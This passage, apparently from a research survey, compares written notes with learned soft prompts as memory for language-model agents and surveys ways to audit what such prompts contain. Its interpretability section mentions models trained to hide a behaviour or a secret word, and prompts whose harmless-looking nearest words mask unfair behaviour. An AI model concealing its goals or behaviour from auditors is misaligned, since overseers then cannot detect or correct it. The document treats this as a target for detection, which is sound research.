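Exact facts are better kept as written text than in a learned prompt. In one of Anthropic's tests, several agents analysed contracts and updated a shared table at the same time, and the table ended up with only 41 of 57 required facts. Lorica reports that rebuilding it with one page per contract, quoting the terms word for word, captured all 57. The facts were missing because the agents coordinated poorly, and changing how they filed the text was enough to fix the problem. Learned prompts hold such details poorly, as Hardalov and colleagues found when they heavily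 compressed earnings reports. Even storing experience in a model's full weights lost about a third of the benefit of past attempts in Gou and colleagues' software tests.

For procedures, the results depend on the task. SoftSkill's learned prompt beat the written skill at searching office documents but did much worse at editing spreadsheets. Written memory can also store a procedure as a program, which vectors can't do. The software can test the program on known examples before saving it, then run it again later without the model having to interpret anything.

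Whether a learned prompt or a written note uses fewer resources depends on how often the agent needs what it has stored. Writing a note takes far less compute than training a prompt, but using the prompt takes less memory and requires no search. In Llama 3.1 8B's cache, a prompt of 20 vectors would fill 2.5 MiB, compared with 46 MiB for one of Lewis's original exchanges and 11.7 GB for 89,000 tokens of files. Training a prompt can therefore be worthwhile for a habit that matters at nearly every step, but not for a fact that the agent needs twice a year.

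Written memory is also easier to update, because an agent can correct a line in a file between two steps, while a learned prompt needs another training run. But because writing is easy, an agent can also accumulate outdated notes. Much of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded in its 413 files soon stopped being true.

Text also moves more easily between models, but a model can read another model's notes and still fail to use them well. When both models had the instructions, Qwen opened the program that GLM had saved for the current puzzle in 30 of the last 50 rounds of the puzzle stream. The program gave the right answer in 27 of those rounds, but Qwen solved only 17. When GLM had the instructions and Qwen didn't, Qwen opened the right program in only seven rounds. Instructions for handling memory also need adjusting when the model changes. Lorica notes that more explicit instructions raised an older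 model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's tests, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. Moving a learned prompt is riskier, since one of Tao and colleagues' converted prompts made the new model much worse at maths.

Written memory makes the most sense for a capable model, perhaps a closed one, that needs precise details from a known source, while a learned prompt makes the most sense for an open model that runs very often, needs the same habits each time and doesn't reliably follow notes. The experiments on the two approaches barely overlap. Anthropic's best results with notes come from models far larger than any with a published learned prompt, and learned prompts have worked best on small models, which tend to use notes poorly.

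### Looking up experience and inserting it as vectors

Compression and lookup solve different problems. Compression determines how much room each piece of experience takes, and lookup determines which pieces the model gets. Lewis got the best search results by using compressed and original text together, and Anthropic's wiki and search did better together than either did alone. Suri and Manocha's adapter, a form of trained memory, also did best when combined with looked-up passages.

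Lookup can also come first, as when Hardalov and colleagues used a text search to decide which trained prefixes to load. The two approaches compete when a developer tries to skip lookup and train one prompt on everything. In the Hardalov study, a single shared prefix did worse than separate ones, though the right separate prefix was always chosen in that comparison.

*ExpWeaver*, a system presented at the ICML conference in 2026, removes the text from both steps. It stores each past experience as vectors taken from the language model's own internal activations. As the model writes an answer, the system searches these vectors again at every token, blends the best matches through attention, and adds the result to the model's current state. In general form, such an addition is

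new state = h + g · m

where h is the current internal vector, m is the blend of retrieved experience and g is a gate, a learned value that controls how much of m gets through. When g is close to zero, the memory has no effect. A well-trained gate could therefore leave correct decisions alone, which many of the trained vectors in ScopeMem's tests failed to do.

The biggest difference between ExpWeaver and prime-agent is when they search. Prime-agent picked six notes before the model had seen the puzzle, while ExpWeaver can retrieve something different halfway through an answer. ExpWeaver also trains the whole process by reinforcement learning, so a search that leads to a better answer becomes more likely. In the harnesses that Lenton and colleagues tested, choosing useless notes did not change how the software chose next time.

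ExpWeaver did best on 12 of 13 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding, scientific prediction and recommendation, beating the strongest alternative by more than 6.8%. Systems that retrieved text used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as ExpWeaver. Its lead grew to 16.3% in new subject areas where it had no examples to learn from. In Continual-ARC, by contrast, notes didn't help with new puzzles at all, but the tasks are very different. Most of ExpWeaver's tasks look like single questions rather than long attempts with tools, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that has to take fifty actions in a row.

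Hybrids like this have weaknesses of both approaches. The search can still return the wrong experience, and once that experience has been converted into vectors, nobody can read what it contributed. Mem-W, which picked the wrong app from a sharing menu, is also such a hybrid. An agent reading the old trajectory as text might have made the same mistake, but an engineer could have found the app's outdated position in the transcript.

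A simpler combination would use a learned prompt for working habits and a searchable store for facts and tested programs, since that is the material each handles best. EvoSC comes closest to this, but it trains its prompt on both habits and facts, so its small gain doesn't show how well separating them would work.

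## What happens when new experience keeps arriving?

An agent in daily use keeps producing new trajectories, so its learned prompt soon falls behind what it has experienced. A developer can bring the agent's memory up to date in four ways:

| Way to update | What the agent forgets | What the developer must keep | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one new prompt on all records | Only what the prompt can't hold | Every record | More for each update |
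| Continue training the old prompt | Older experience, as new training overwrites it | The prompt and the new records | The same for each update |
| Add a new prompt for each batch | Nothing stored, but the agent may load the wrong prompt | Every prompt | The same for each training run, but more for lookup |
| Have a trained network rewrite a fixed-size memory | Whatever the network gives little weight | The memory and the network | A lot once, then very little |

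Retraining on all accumulated experience is the safest choice and the slowest. If each day adds one batch of equal size, a year of nightly updates processes 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 batches, compared with 365 if each run uses only the new batch. The developer can cap the length of each run, but then training spends less time on each record as more records accumulate.

Training the old prompt on new records alone takes little compute, but Shepard's experiments showed that the developer has to keep some of the old data and mix it in. Training a separate prompt, as ELM does, leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But a year of nightly prompts with 20 vectors each would fill 7,300 positions if the agent loaded them all, and Hardalov and colleagues' separately trained prefixes interfered with one another. The agent therefore has to search for the right prompt.

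### Why repeated rounds can make an agent worse

Most experiments on consolidation stop after one round. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* and found that an agent could end up worse than it began. Their agents, built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, answered questions by searching the web, opening pages and running code. In each round, the agent attempted training tasks, a language model turned the attempts into written lessons, and context distillation moved the lessons' effect into the agent's weights. The updated agent then gathered the experience for the next round and served as its own teacher.

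The table shows the 4B agent's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require navigating websites. The untrained model scored 16.6%. The "teacher" column gives the agent's score after round 2 with its new lessons in context. In that form, it served as the teacher for round 3.

| Who wrote the lessons, and when the teacher saw them | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher for round 3 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
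| The agent's own model, all from the start | 21.0 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| The agent's own model, chosen for each step | 29.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4, all from the start | 25.9 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4, chosen for each step | 30.6 | 30.7 | 34.6 | 33.1 |

When the agent could see DeepSeek's lessons from the start, its accuracy looked fine after two rounds, then fell by more than half in the next. The teacher column shows that after two rounds the agent already did far worse with lessons in its context than without them, and the next round trained it to behave the same way. In all four rows, the student finished within 1.5 points of its teacher. On GAIA, whose questions came from outside the training data, both collapses again followed a weak teacher, although the best student beat its teacher by 8.6 points. A developer could test the teacher before each round and stop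 if it has become worse than the student.

Advice that helps at one step can do harm at another. A lesson about when to stop searching is useful near the end of a task, but an agent that follows it at the beginning never searches. The third-round agent answered without using any tools in 63.8% of cases when the teacher had seen every lesson from the start, but never did so when a language model picked lessons to suit each step.

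Training on lessons about particular attempts raised the agent's accuracy in the first round, but later rounds reduced it to below its starting level. In a sample of these lessons, 93.9% contained names or other strings specific to one question, and only 3.7% contained a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of lessons written as general principles.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend general principles, lessons chosen for each step, and training on the teacher's own successful attempts, as in the bottom row. They also tried having the teacher judge the student's attempts instead. The 4B agent then scored 35.0% after one round, the highest first-round result, but fell to 31.5% by the third, still nearly twice the untrained score. The recommended method prevents this decline, but it gained 14.0 points in the first round and only 2.5 in the next two combined.

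A learned prompt may have an advantage here. Chen and colleagues use the latest version of the agent as the teacher, so damage from one round carries over into the next. EvoSC's teacher is the frozen model reading old trajectories without the learned prompt, so bad training can't change it. Damage could still return through the trajectories, since the agent that produces them uses the prompt. Nobody appears to have trained a learned prompt over repeated rounds of new experience and reported the score after each one.

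### Practising old material without the old records

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model keeps what it has learned when new information arrives piece by piece. The system changes the model's weights, so its results apply only indirectly to prompts. The paper's first measure, the consolidation rate, is another name for the retained gain, the share of the text's benefit that remains once the text is gone. The second, the retention rate, is the model's score on other tasks after training divided by its score before. Neither is enough alone. On ALFWorld's household tasks, one version of Cortex gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a consolidation rate of 101% but a retention rate of only 23%, while another version scored 97% and 95%.

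The consolidation rate also becomes erratic when written experience helps only a little. On a set of airline and retail service tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 60.3% of the time without written experience and 64.7% with it. The two versions of Cortex succeeded 62.0% and 56.3% of the time, less than six points apart, but their consolidation rates were 38.5% and −92.3%.

Cortex first has the model read the new text and write questions whose answers the text would affect. For example, given a text saying that a company has moved its head office to Oslo, the model might write a question about which country's public holidays the office observes. The rest works much like self-study, except that training also matches the model's internal state after every layer. For agent tasks, Cortex uses tasks from a training environment instead of generated questions and keeps only successful attempts.

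Cortex stores each update in a small addition to the feed-forward networks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. The Structural version adds new units to these networks, while the Synaptic version adds a LoRA-style change to their existing matrices. Cortex freezes all earlier additions before training the next one.

In the longest test, Zhang, He and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-14B 50 changed facts, one after another. At the end, the Structural version had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The Synaptic version had rates of 80.6% and 97.2%. The best competing method, an older fact-editing technique called ROME, had a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

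Much of this success depends on replay. Cortex discards each old text but keeps the questions written about it. Before every update, the current model answers the old questions, and training penalizes the new addition for changing those answers. After 25 further edits, accuracy on the first 25 facts was above 96% with replay. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for the Structural version and 8.0% for the Synaptic one. The earlier additions remained unchanged, but the later ones had altered the computation around them. A developer who adds a new prompt for each batch and loads all the prompts together should expect a similar problem, even if the old prompts don't change.

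Replay should also work for learned prompts, since it needs only the old questions and a model that can answer them. Questions usually take less space than transcripts, but the collection still grows with every update. Because the model supplies its own answers, replay can also preserve its mistakes. Zhang, He and colleagues chose 50 facts that don't contradict one another, so Cortex never had to replace something it had learned earlier. If a fact changed twice, replaying the old questions about it would reinforce the outdated answer unless the developer removed those questions.

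The Structural version was much better at recalling new facts than at drawing inferences from them. It answered 95.3% of direct questions correctly, but only 49.4% of those that required a further inference. The second figure was already as low as 52.4% immediately after each edit, so forgetting explains little of the weakness, and most of it comes from the initial learning. Each edit also added 740,000 parameters to store a text of at most 141 tokens, about nine times as many parameters as in EvoSC's whole prompt for Llama 3.1 8B.

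### Rewriting a memory of fixed size

*RPMem* avoids training while the agent is in use. A network trained in advance reads each new session and turns it into a block of numbers, q, which always has the same size. A much smaller network, the gate, blends this block into the existing memory, h:

new h = z · old h + (1 − z) · q

The gate uses the old memory and the new session to compute a z between 0 and 1 for each number. A decoder then turns h into a LoRA adapter for the frozen model. In principle, a decoder could produce a trained prefix instead. With 64 sessions in memory, an update took 0.043 seconds and the memory took up 36.6 MiB, the same as after one session.

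A memory of fixed size has to lose some information as new sessions arrive. Each new session multiplies an older session's share of the memory by the gate's value, z. If z were always 0.9, a session would keep 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.2% of its original share after 60 updates, while at 0.99 it would keep 55%. The gate learns its values from examples of the intended use. On PERMA, a test of keeping track of a user's preferences, sessions that introduced a new topic kept 1.31 times as much of their original share after one update as sessions that added detail to a familiar topic, and 6.64 times as much after 60. New sessions also displaced older material on their own topic more than material on other topics, which makes sense if preferences change.

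With Qwen3-8B, RPMem scored 85.5% on PERMA, compared with 72.5% for pasting the full history into the context. Simpler ways of combining the same sessions did much worse: keeping only the latest session scored 53.6%, averaging the blocks scored 45.5%, and joining all the adapters scored 13.8%, about the same as random guessing among eight options.

PERMA is multiple choice, so these scores don't measure whether the memory could supply an exact file name or error code. On PersonaMem-v2, another test with long user histories, RPMem answered only 40.2% of questions correctly, but still more than any rival. The adapters also lowered the model's score for following instructions from 81.7% to 77.9%. Preparation took about 338 GPU-hours, and each new application needs its own gate, which took 13 minutes to train in one case. This gradual fading can't replace deliberate deletion, because the gate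 controls what is lost and some trace of a session may remain.

### When old experience becomes wrong

An agent sometimes ought to forget what it has learned, and this applies to written memory too, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *TEPA*. In their main test, an agent picked a tool for each of 160 tasks, and the hidden rule about which tool works reversed partway through. During the reversal, an agent with no memory succeeded 31% of the time, while one that kept adding notes and never removed any succeeded only 21% of the time. The same notes had worked well under the old rule. A repeat with real files and programs gave almost the same results.

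Letting new notes replace old ones didn't help, and success stayed at 21%. This system saved a note only after a success, and an agent that kept following the old note rarely had a new success to save.

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, reached 95%. It files each note under a key, which identifies what the note is about, and counts the later outcomes that support it (s) and contradict it (f). It then estimates the note's reliability as

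(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

When this value falls below 0.3, TEPA moves the note to an archive that the agent doesn't normally read. A note with ten successes and no failures starts at 11/12 and would need 25 failures to fall that far, which is much too slow after a long stable period. TEPA therefore also archives a note when it has at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them were successes. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few attempts after the reversal, before this rule took effect.

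A fixed program acted as the agent in these tests, so they show what happens when an agent relies completely on its notes. A language model might detect that a note has stopped working. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a separate test where the notes stated each changed fact outright. It scored 58% with append-only notes and 89% with either TEPA or simple replacement. TEPA scored 4% on questions that required combining several facts. It also can't work unless the software can tell that two notes concern the same thing.

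Simply replacing old information is also risky, because the new information may be wrong. *MoM* (2026) tests this by replacing a correct value with a mistaken one, then withdrawing the mistake without repeating the original. When the memory had accepted the mistake, it could always restore the original value if it had kept a copy, but never if it had deleted it.

A learned prompt has no keys or archive, so the developer can't remove a single outdated preference on its own. If the training data cover months in which one tool worked, the agent will probably keep favouring that tool after it stops working. Retraining without the outdated records would help, provided that the developer still has them and can tell which they are. Facts that are likely to change are therefore better kept as text.

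### Moving the memory to a new model

Companies also replace the model behind an agent, and written memory survives this with little loss. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a system that keeps exact records of conversations, and an index, outside the model. When Microsoft's Phi took over records built up with Qwen3-4B, it scored 49.7 on questions about the conversations, the same as when it processed the full history itself. Mistral scored 45.5 with the inherited records and 45.2 after processing the history. Stronger models also scored higher with the same memory. As it passed through a series of Qwen models, the score rose from 54.1 with 4 billion parameters to 62.3 with 32 billion.

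Learned prompts are much less portable. A developer can't load a soft prompt directly into a model whose embeddings have a different length, and the prompt may not work even when the lengths match. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) tested soft prompts across older models whose embeddings were all 768 numbers long. The prompts transferred very poorly, except between some models and the smaller ones distilled from them.

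Converting an old prompt for use in a new model can help. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with soft prompts in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They also found that a prompt from another model is a good starting point for new training, so an old prompt may save time even if it doesn't work by itself. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) gives a conversion method that needs no training on the new model's task. But conversion is unreliable, as Tao and colleagues' maths prompt showed.

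In the most recent direct test, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs, then loaded them unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B, a neighbouring version in the same model family. The newer model's average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while the original model had reached 14.7 with the same prompts. The newer model's score rose on 13 of the 20 image collections, by an average of 2.9 points, and fell on the other seven, by an average of 3.1, so a developer would have to test each prompt before using it. The test involved no sequences of actions, so agents' prompts may transfer better or worse.

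RPMem is meant to make trained memory portable by keeping h independent of the model that uses it. A new model needs only a new decoder, which took 247 GPU-hours to train for Qwen3.5-9B. Switching models still reduces accuracy, however. On one part of PERMA, accuracy was 85.4% when Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-4B partway through a history, compared with 91.2% when the 8B model was used throughout. Switching from the 8B model to the 4B model gave 76.0%.

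All users can share the same decoder, so the computation per user falls as the number of users grows. *RPMem* estimates that with a new model every month and 10,000 users, its memory takes less computation than looking up written notes if each user asks more than 13 questions a day. With 1,000 users, the threshold is 159 questions a day.

The work can't be shared in this way when each user has a separately trained prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues' half-hour training run on eight chips took four GPU-hours per prefix. If 10,000 users each had such a prefix, retraining them all would take 40,000 GPU-hours every time the model changed. Retraining would also require the original transcripts, so a developer who deletes them after consolidation makes the agent's memory dependent on a single model.

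## Can anyone read what a learned prompt contains?

Researchers can sometimes work out the general task a soft prompt is for, but nobody appears to have recovered a specific lesson from an agent's learned prompt. Auditors can learn more from training records and from experiments on the agent's behaviour.

One of the lessons that Yu and colleagues publish for knowledge-graph tasks tells the agent to call the relations tool, which lists the kinds of link an entity has, before the neighbours tool, which follows one of those links. The agent could also pick up this habit from its learned prompt, since the successful attempts that EvoSC's teacher reads may call the tools in this order. How an auditor would investigate the lesson depends on where the agent stores it.

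| Question | Written note | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent learn? | Read the note | Test the agent's behaviour or try to translate the vectors |
| Which trajectory did it come from? | Look up the source, if the software recorded it | Retrain without the suspected trajectory |
| Did it affect this action? | Delete the note and repeat the decision | Unload the whole prompt and repeat the decision |

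Even a written note can be traced to its source only if the system keeps good records. EvoSC's pseudocode doesn't save failed attempts or link its error lessons to the attempts behind them. An auditor could read the rule about tool order but couldn't check it against the mistake that prompted it.

### Why the nearest words mislead

The vectors in a soft prompt are as long as word embeddings, so an obvious way to read them is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can fail. They picked a text in advance and trained a soft prompt to do an unrelated task while staying close to that text:

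loss = task loss + γ · (squared distance from the text's embeddings, averaged over positions)

Each prompt started as the embeddings of the chosen text. With γ set to 0.01, training could move the vectors far enough to do the task, but this rarely changed their nearest words. Khashabi and colleagues repeated this with 62 texts (32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences) on five classification tasks, using GPT-2 Large.

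Prompts restricted to stay close to a chosen text lost 0.6% to 2.3% accuracy on average compared with unrestricted prompts of the same length. On four of the five tasks, their nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One prompt whose nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy. Another, whose nearest words were a line of program code, rated film reviews about as well as an unrestricted prompt. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task were no more accurate than the rest.

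A learned prompt can behave very differently from what its nearest words suggest because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and a deep network can turn small differences between them into very different behaviour. The experiment shows that sensible-looking nearest words aren't evidence of what a prompt does. It doesn't show that they are misleading for every prompt, because Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts deliberately. They warn that a developer could sell a prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly and reassure customers by showing them its harmless nearest words.

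The same thing could happen by accident. Tao and colleagues' SoftSkill prompts start as the embeddings of a written skill. If training moves them only slightly, their nearest words will still be those of the original document, and an auditor who reads those words will miss what training added. A trained prefix can't be read this way at all, because the keys and values inside a layer aren't word embeddings.

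### Asking the model what its prompt means

A model that can use a soft prompt may also be able to describe it. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) run the model on the soft prompt and copy the resulting internal vectors into blank positions in a second input. That input lists descriptions of other tasks, so the model continues the pattern with another description. For a prompt trained on film reviews, one description the model produced was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

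Ramati and colleagues tested this method, called InSPEcT, on classification tasks with two Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks. InSPEcT also revealed biases the prompts had learned. In a well-known set of sentence pairs, certain words tend to appear with certain answers, so a model can guess the answer without understanding the sentences. The model's predictions usually leaned toward an answer when the prompt's description contained words associated with it, and showed no lean on average when the description contained no such words.

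That is close to what someone auditing an agent would want, but InSPEcT is fragile. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) found that its results depend heavily on which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go into. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 such combinations, and most give nonsense. On a large collection of new classification tasks, InSPEcT named none of the correct categories, even with the best combination the paper found.

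Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, offer a way to check a model's description of what it has learned. They added one new word to the vocabulary of a frozen Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding, so that using the word in a request produced a certain kind of answer, for example a single sentence. They then asked Gemma to describe the word and replaced the word with that description in the request. If the description is right, the model should behave much the same.

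Across seven traits, the trained vectors closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, compared with 83% for Gemma's longer descriptions. The results varied by trait. A vector that made Gemma use the word "like" more often closed the whole gap, while its description closed only 32%.

An auditor could test the lesson about tool order the same way, by replacing the learned prompt with the model's description of it and counting how often the agent still calls the relations tool first. A description can pass this test even if it makes no sense to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences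 to 4.

### A translator for soft prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator that turns soft prompts into text. Their prompts, each made of 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, resemble EvoSC's. They trained thousands of these prompts on tasks with known descriptions, then trained a copy of the model to produce each description from the vectors. On new classification tasks, the translator named 80% of the categories on average.

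Kongsomjit and colleagues used the translations as ordinary text prompts on a broader range of tasks. The translations scored 0.22 on a measure of text overlap, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts, so the researchers report that the translations keep 32% of the performance. This figure probably understates how well the translator works, because even the correct task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt seems to contain much that a task description leaves out, such as how to find the answer and how to format it.

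When the translator fails, its output still reads well, so readers can't spot the mistake from the wording. Given a prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, it produced an instruction to sort messages into invitations, calls for retweets and general information.

The translator also learned only from descriptions of what each task is, so it can't describe how a prompt solves the task. For EvoSC's prompt, it could at best produce something like "answer questions using a knowledge graph", with nothing about which tool comes first. A developer who wanted that detail would have to train many prompts on known working habits and use them as examples for the translator. Training a translator took about three days on an A100 GPU, and every base model needs its own.

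### Models that describe activations

Most work on interpreting vectors concerns activations, the internal vectors a model computes as it processes text. The methods below were tested on ordinary activations or on models with retrained weights, not on learned prompts.

An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on an earlier method called LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations, for instance about hidden instructions behind a conversation. They trained on about a million examples that also included classification and guessing nearby text. To give the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder position:

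new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

One test used the oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, although its training had not included activations from a retrained model. The formula may cause problems with learned prompts, because it keeps a vector's direction but discards its length. Hewitt and colleagues found that training can make an embedding unusually long, and this length may affect what the embedding does.

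Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) got much weaker results on new tasks in *current activation oracles are hard to use*. About half of the oracle's answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning were vague. Correct answers can also mislead, because the oracle may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. To test this, they gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary figure, then took pairs of identical neutral phrases from its reasoning on the two versions. The oracle classified both phrases the same way in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

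An oracle could make the same mistake with an agent, inferring from the task alone that the agent plans to list an entity's relations. A fair test would compare activations from the same text with and without the learned prompt loaded. One hopeful sign is that when Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

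In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracle's training data and used activations from several layers. Its score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but its answers still often contained made-up details. Repeating a question helps to catch these. In a secret-word test, 46.6% of answers were correct. When they kept only words that at least eight of ten answers agreed on, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had such a word.

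*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The themes in these descriptions are more reliable than the details. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. An auditor might therefore trust a description that says an agent is exploring before it acts, but not one that names the tool it will use.

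Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one behaviour to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found some in which the message was in English but the answer was still in the original language. They needed access to the training data to confirm the hypothesis they had drawn from the descriptions.

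Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a LoRA adapter that makes a retrained model report what it has learned. They gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours and trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own. They tested it on 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. An auditing agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With another model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 learned habits but never the goal they all served.

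The same approach might work for learned prompts, but it would need new training examples. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a retrained model's weights as θ₀ + τ, where τ is the change the adapter has to describe. With a learned prompt, τ is zero and the change is in the input.

### What the structure of a prefix reveals

*Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) directly examined prefixes trained on documents rather than agents' trajectories. During training, the keys, which determine how much attention each position gets, hardly changed direction. The values, which determine what a position contributes, often rotated about ten times as much.

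Diaz then took a prefix trained on patient records and replaced its keys with those from a prefix trained on other material. Both prefixes had started from the same Wikipedia article. Llama 3.1 8B answered 76 of 200 questions correctly with the original keys and 68 with the replacements, so most of what the prefix had learned seems to be in its values.

The drop was small, but many answers changed. The swap made 42 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, and only 34 answers were right both times. Guessing among five options would give about 40 correct answers, so luck probably accounts for many of these changes. Diaz also trained these prefixes for much less time than the best ones in the original work on cartridges.

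The keys therefore mostly reflect the starting text, so an auditor would look in the values for what training added. This doesn't explain what any value means. An auditor could know that an agent's habit of listing relations first is probably in the values and still be unable to find it.

### What an auditor can check without reading the vectors

EvoSC's training produces readable text at almost every stage. The trajectories are text, so an auditor can count how many of the teacher's examples call the relations tool before the neighbours tool. The teacher's actions, which the prompt is trained to imitate, are also text. If the developer saves them, the auditor can check how often the teacher listed relations first.

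The auditor can also run the teacher without any past trajectories. If it still lists relations first, the frozen model already did this by default, and the prompt may have added little. Running the teacher without one trajectory shows whether that trajectory influenced the training target. This takes no retraining, but it tests only the teacher, and the trained prompt may not reproduce all of the teacher's behavior.

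A complete training record would include the prompt's starting values, the trajectories used in each run, their order, the random seed and copies of the prompt saved along the way. The saved copies would show when a habit first appeared. Without this record, the developer may not be able to reproduce the prompt.

These records show what training aimed for, so the auditor also has to test what the agent does. Suppose the agent lists relations first with probability 0.75 when the prompt is loaded and 0.30 when it isn't, roughly as in the worked example for EvoSC's loss. The prompt then makes this action two and a half times as likely. But the agent would sometimes have listed relations first without the prompt, so this test can't prove that the prompt caused the action in a particular case.

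Further tests can show how far the habit extends. Some questions already give the exact name of the link, so listing the relations wastes a step. If the agent still lists them, it has learned a fixed routine rather than a way to find missing information. But behavioural tests only find habits the auditor thinks to look for.

### Leaving out one trajectory

To find out whether a lesson came from a particular trajectory, the developer can train the prompt again without it. For trajectory i:

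effect of i = P(relations first, trained on everything) − P(relations first, trained without i)

If the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60, trajectory i contributed 0.15 to the habit. The developer must remove the trajectory both from the material the teacher reads and from the attempts EvoSC goes through round by round. The teacher must then choose its actions again, because the removed trajectory may have influenced them.

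A result near zero is harder to interpret. If twelve of the twenty trajectories use tools in the same order, leaving out any one of them may have almost no effect, because the other eleven still show that order. But removing all twelve together would eliminate the habit.

Chance also affects the result, since two training runs on the same data can produce different prompts. Suppose that the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of the same size. With k runs on the full data and k without the trajectory, the standard error of the difference is

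0.05 · √(2/k)

With eight runs each, the standard error is 0.025, so an effect of 0.05 would be two standard errors from zero. The table gives the cost of a short training run, assumed to take ten minutes on one GPU, and of a run that takes four GPU-hours, as training did for Eyuboglu and colleagues' prefixes.

| What the auditor tests | Training runs | GPU-hours at 10 minutes per run | GPU-hours at 4 hours per run |
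|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected trajectory | 16 | 2.7 | 64 |
| Each of 20 trajectories | 168 | 28 | 672 |
| Each of 500 trajectories | 4,008 | 668 | 16,032 |

Testing one suspect trajectory is practical, but testing hundreds separately usually takes too many runs. The auditor can instead search the text for every trajectory that shows the habit and leave them all out together, which again takes sixteen runs. If the habit disappears, the auditor can split the group and repeat the test.

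Retraining the prompt without an early trajectory can't remove that trajectory's indirect influence. If the agent learned a habit from it, later trajectories may show the same habit, and a prompt retrained on them will still pick it up. Removing this influence would require rerunning the later tasks with a prompt that had never learned from the early trajectory.

### Are readable notes much easier to audit?

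A developer could reasonably object that written memory is readable only in theory, because few companies will pay someone to read it every week. The files that GLM wrote in Lenton and colleagues' puzzle experiments came to about 89,000 tokens, or 67,000 words. Reading them once at 240 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours, and agents in daily use keep adding to their notes.

A person who has read every note still doesn't know how the agent uses them. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents often overlook or misinterpret condensed lessons: the lessons are too vague, the model has biases in how it processes them, and on some tasks the model already knows enough without them. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long series of connected tasks and reports that updating an agent's stored experience doesn't necessarily lead it to use that experience later. A reviewer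 who saw Hewitt and colleagues' example word, "lack", in a note would probably take it for a typing error, but it could make the agent's answers much shorter.

These objections apply more to the idea that a note explains an action than to using notes to find out what an agent may have learned, because people can search the notes without reading them all. An engineer who suspects a problem with tool order can find, in seconds, every note that mentions the relations tool, and a language model can check the rest for contradictions. No comparable search exists for the 81,920 numbers in EvoSC's prompt for Llama 3.1 8B.

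Notes also allow finer experiments. If all 106 notes that GLM wrote are in the context, an auditor can delete each one in turn and repeat a decision 20 times. With another 20 runs where nothing is deleted, this takes 2,140 model calls and no training. The same test on a learned prompt takes 40 calls, but it can't show which lesson in the prompt mattered.

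## If the experience was bad, can its influence be limited or removed?

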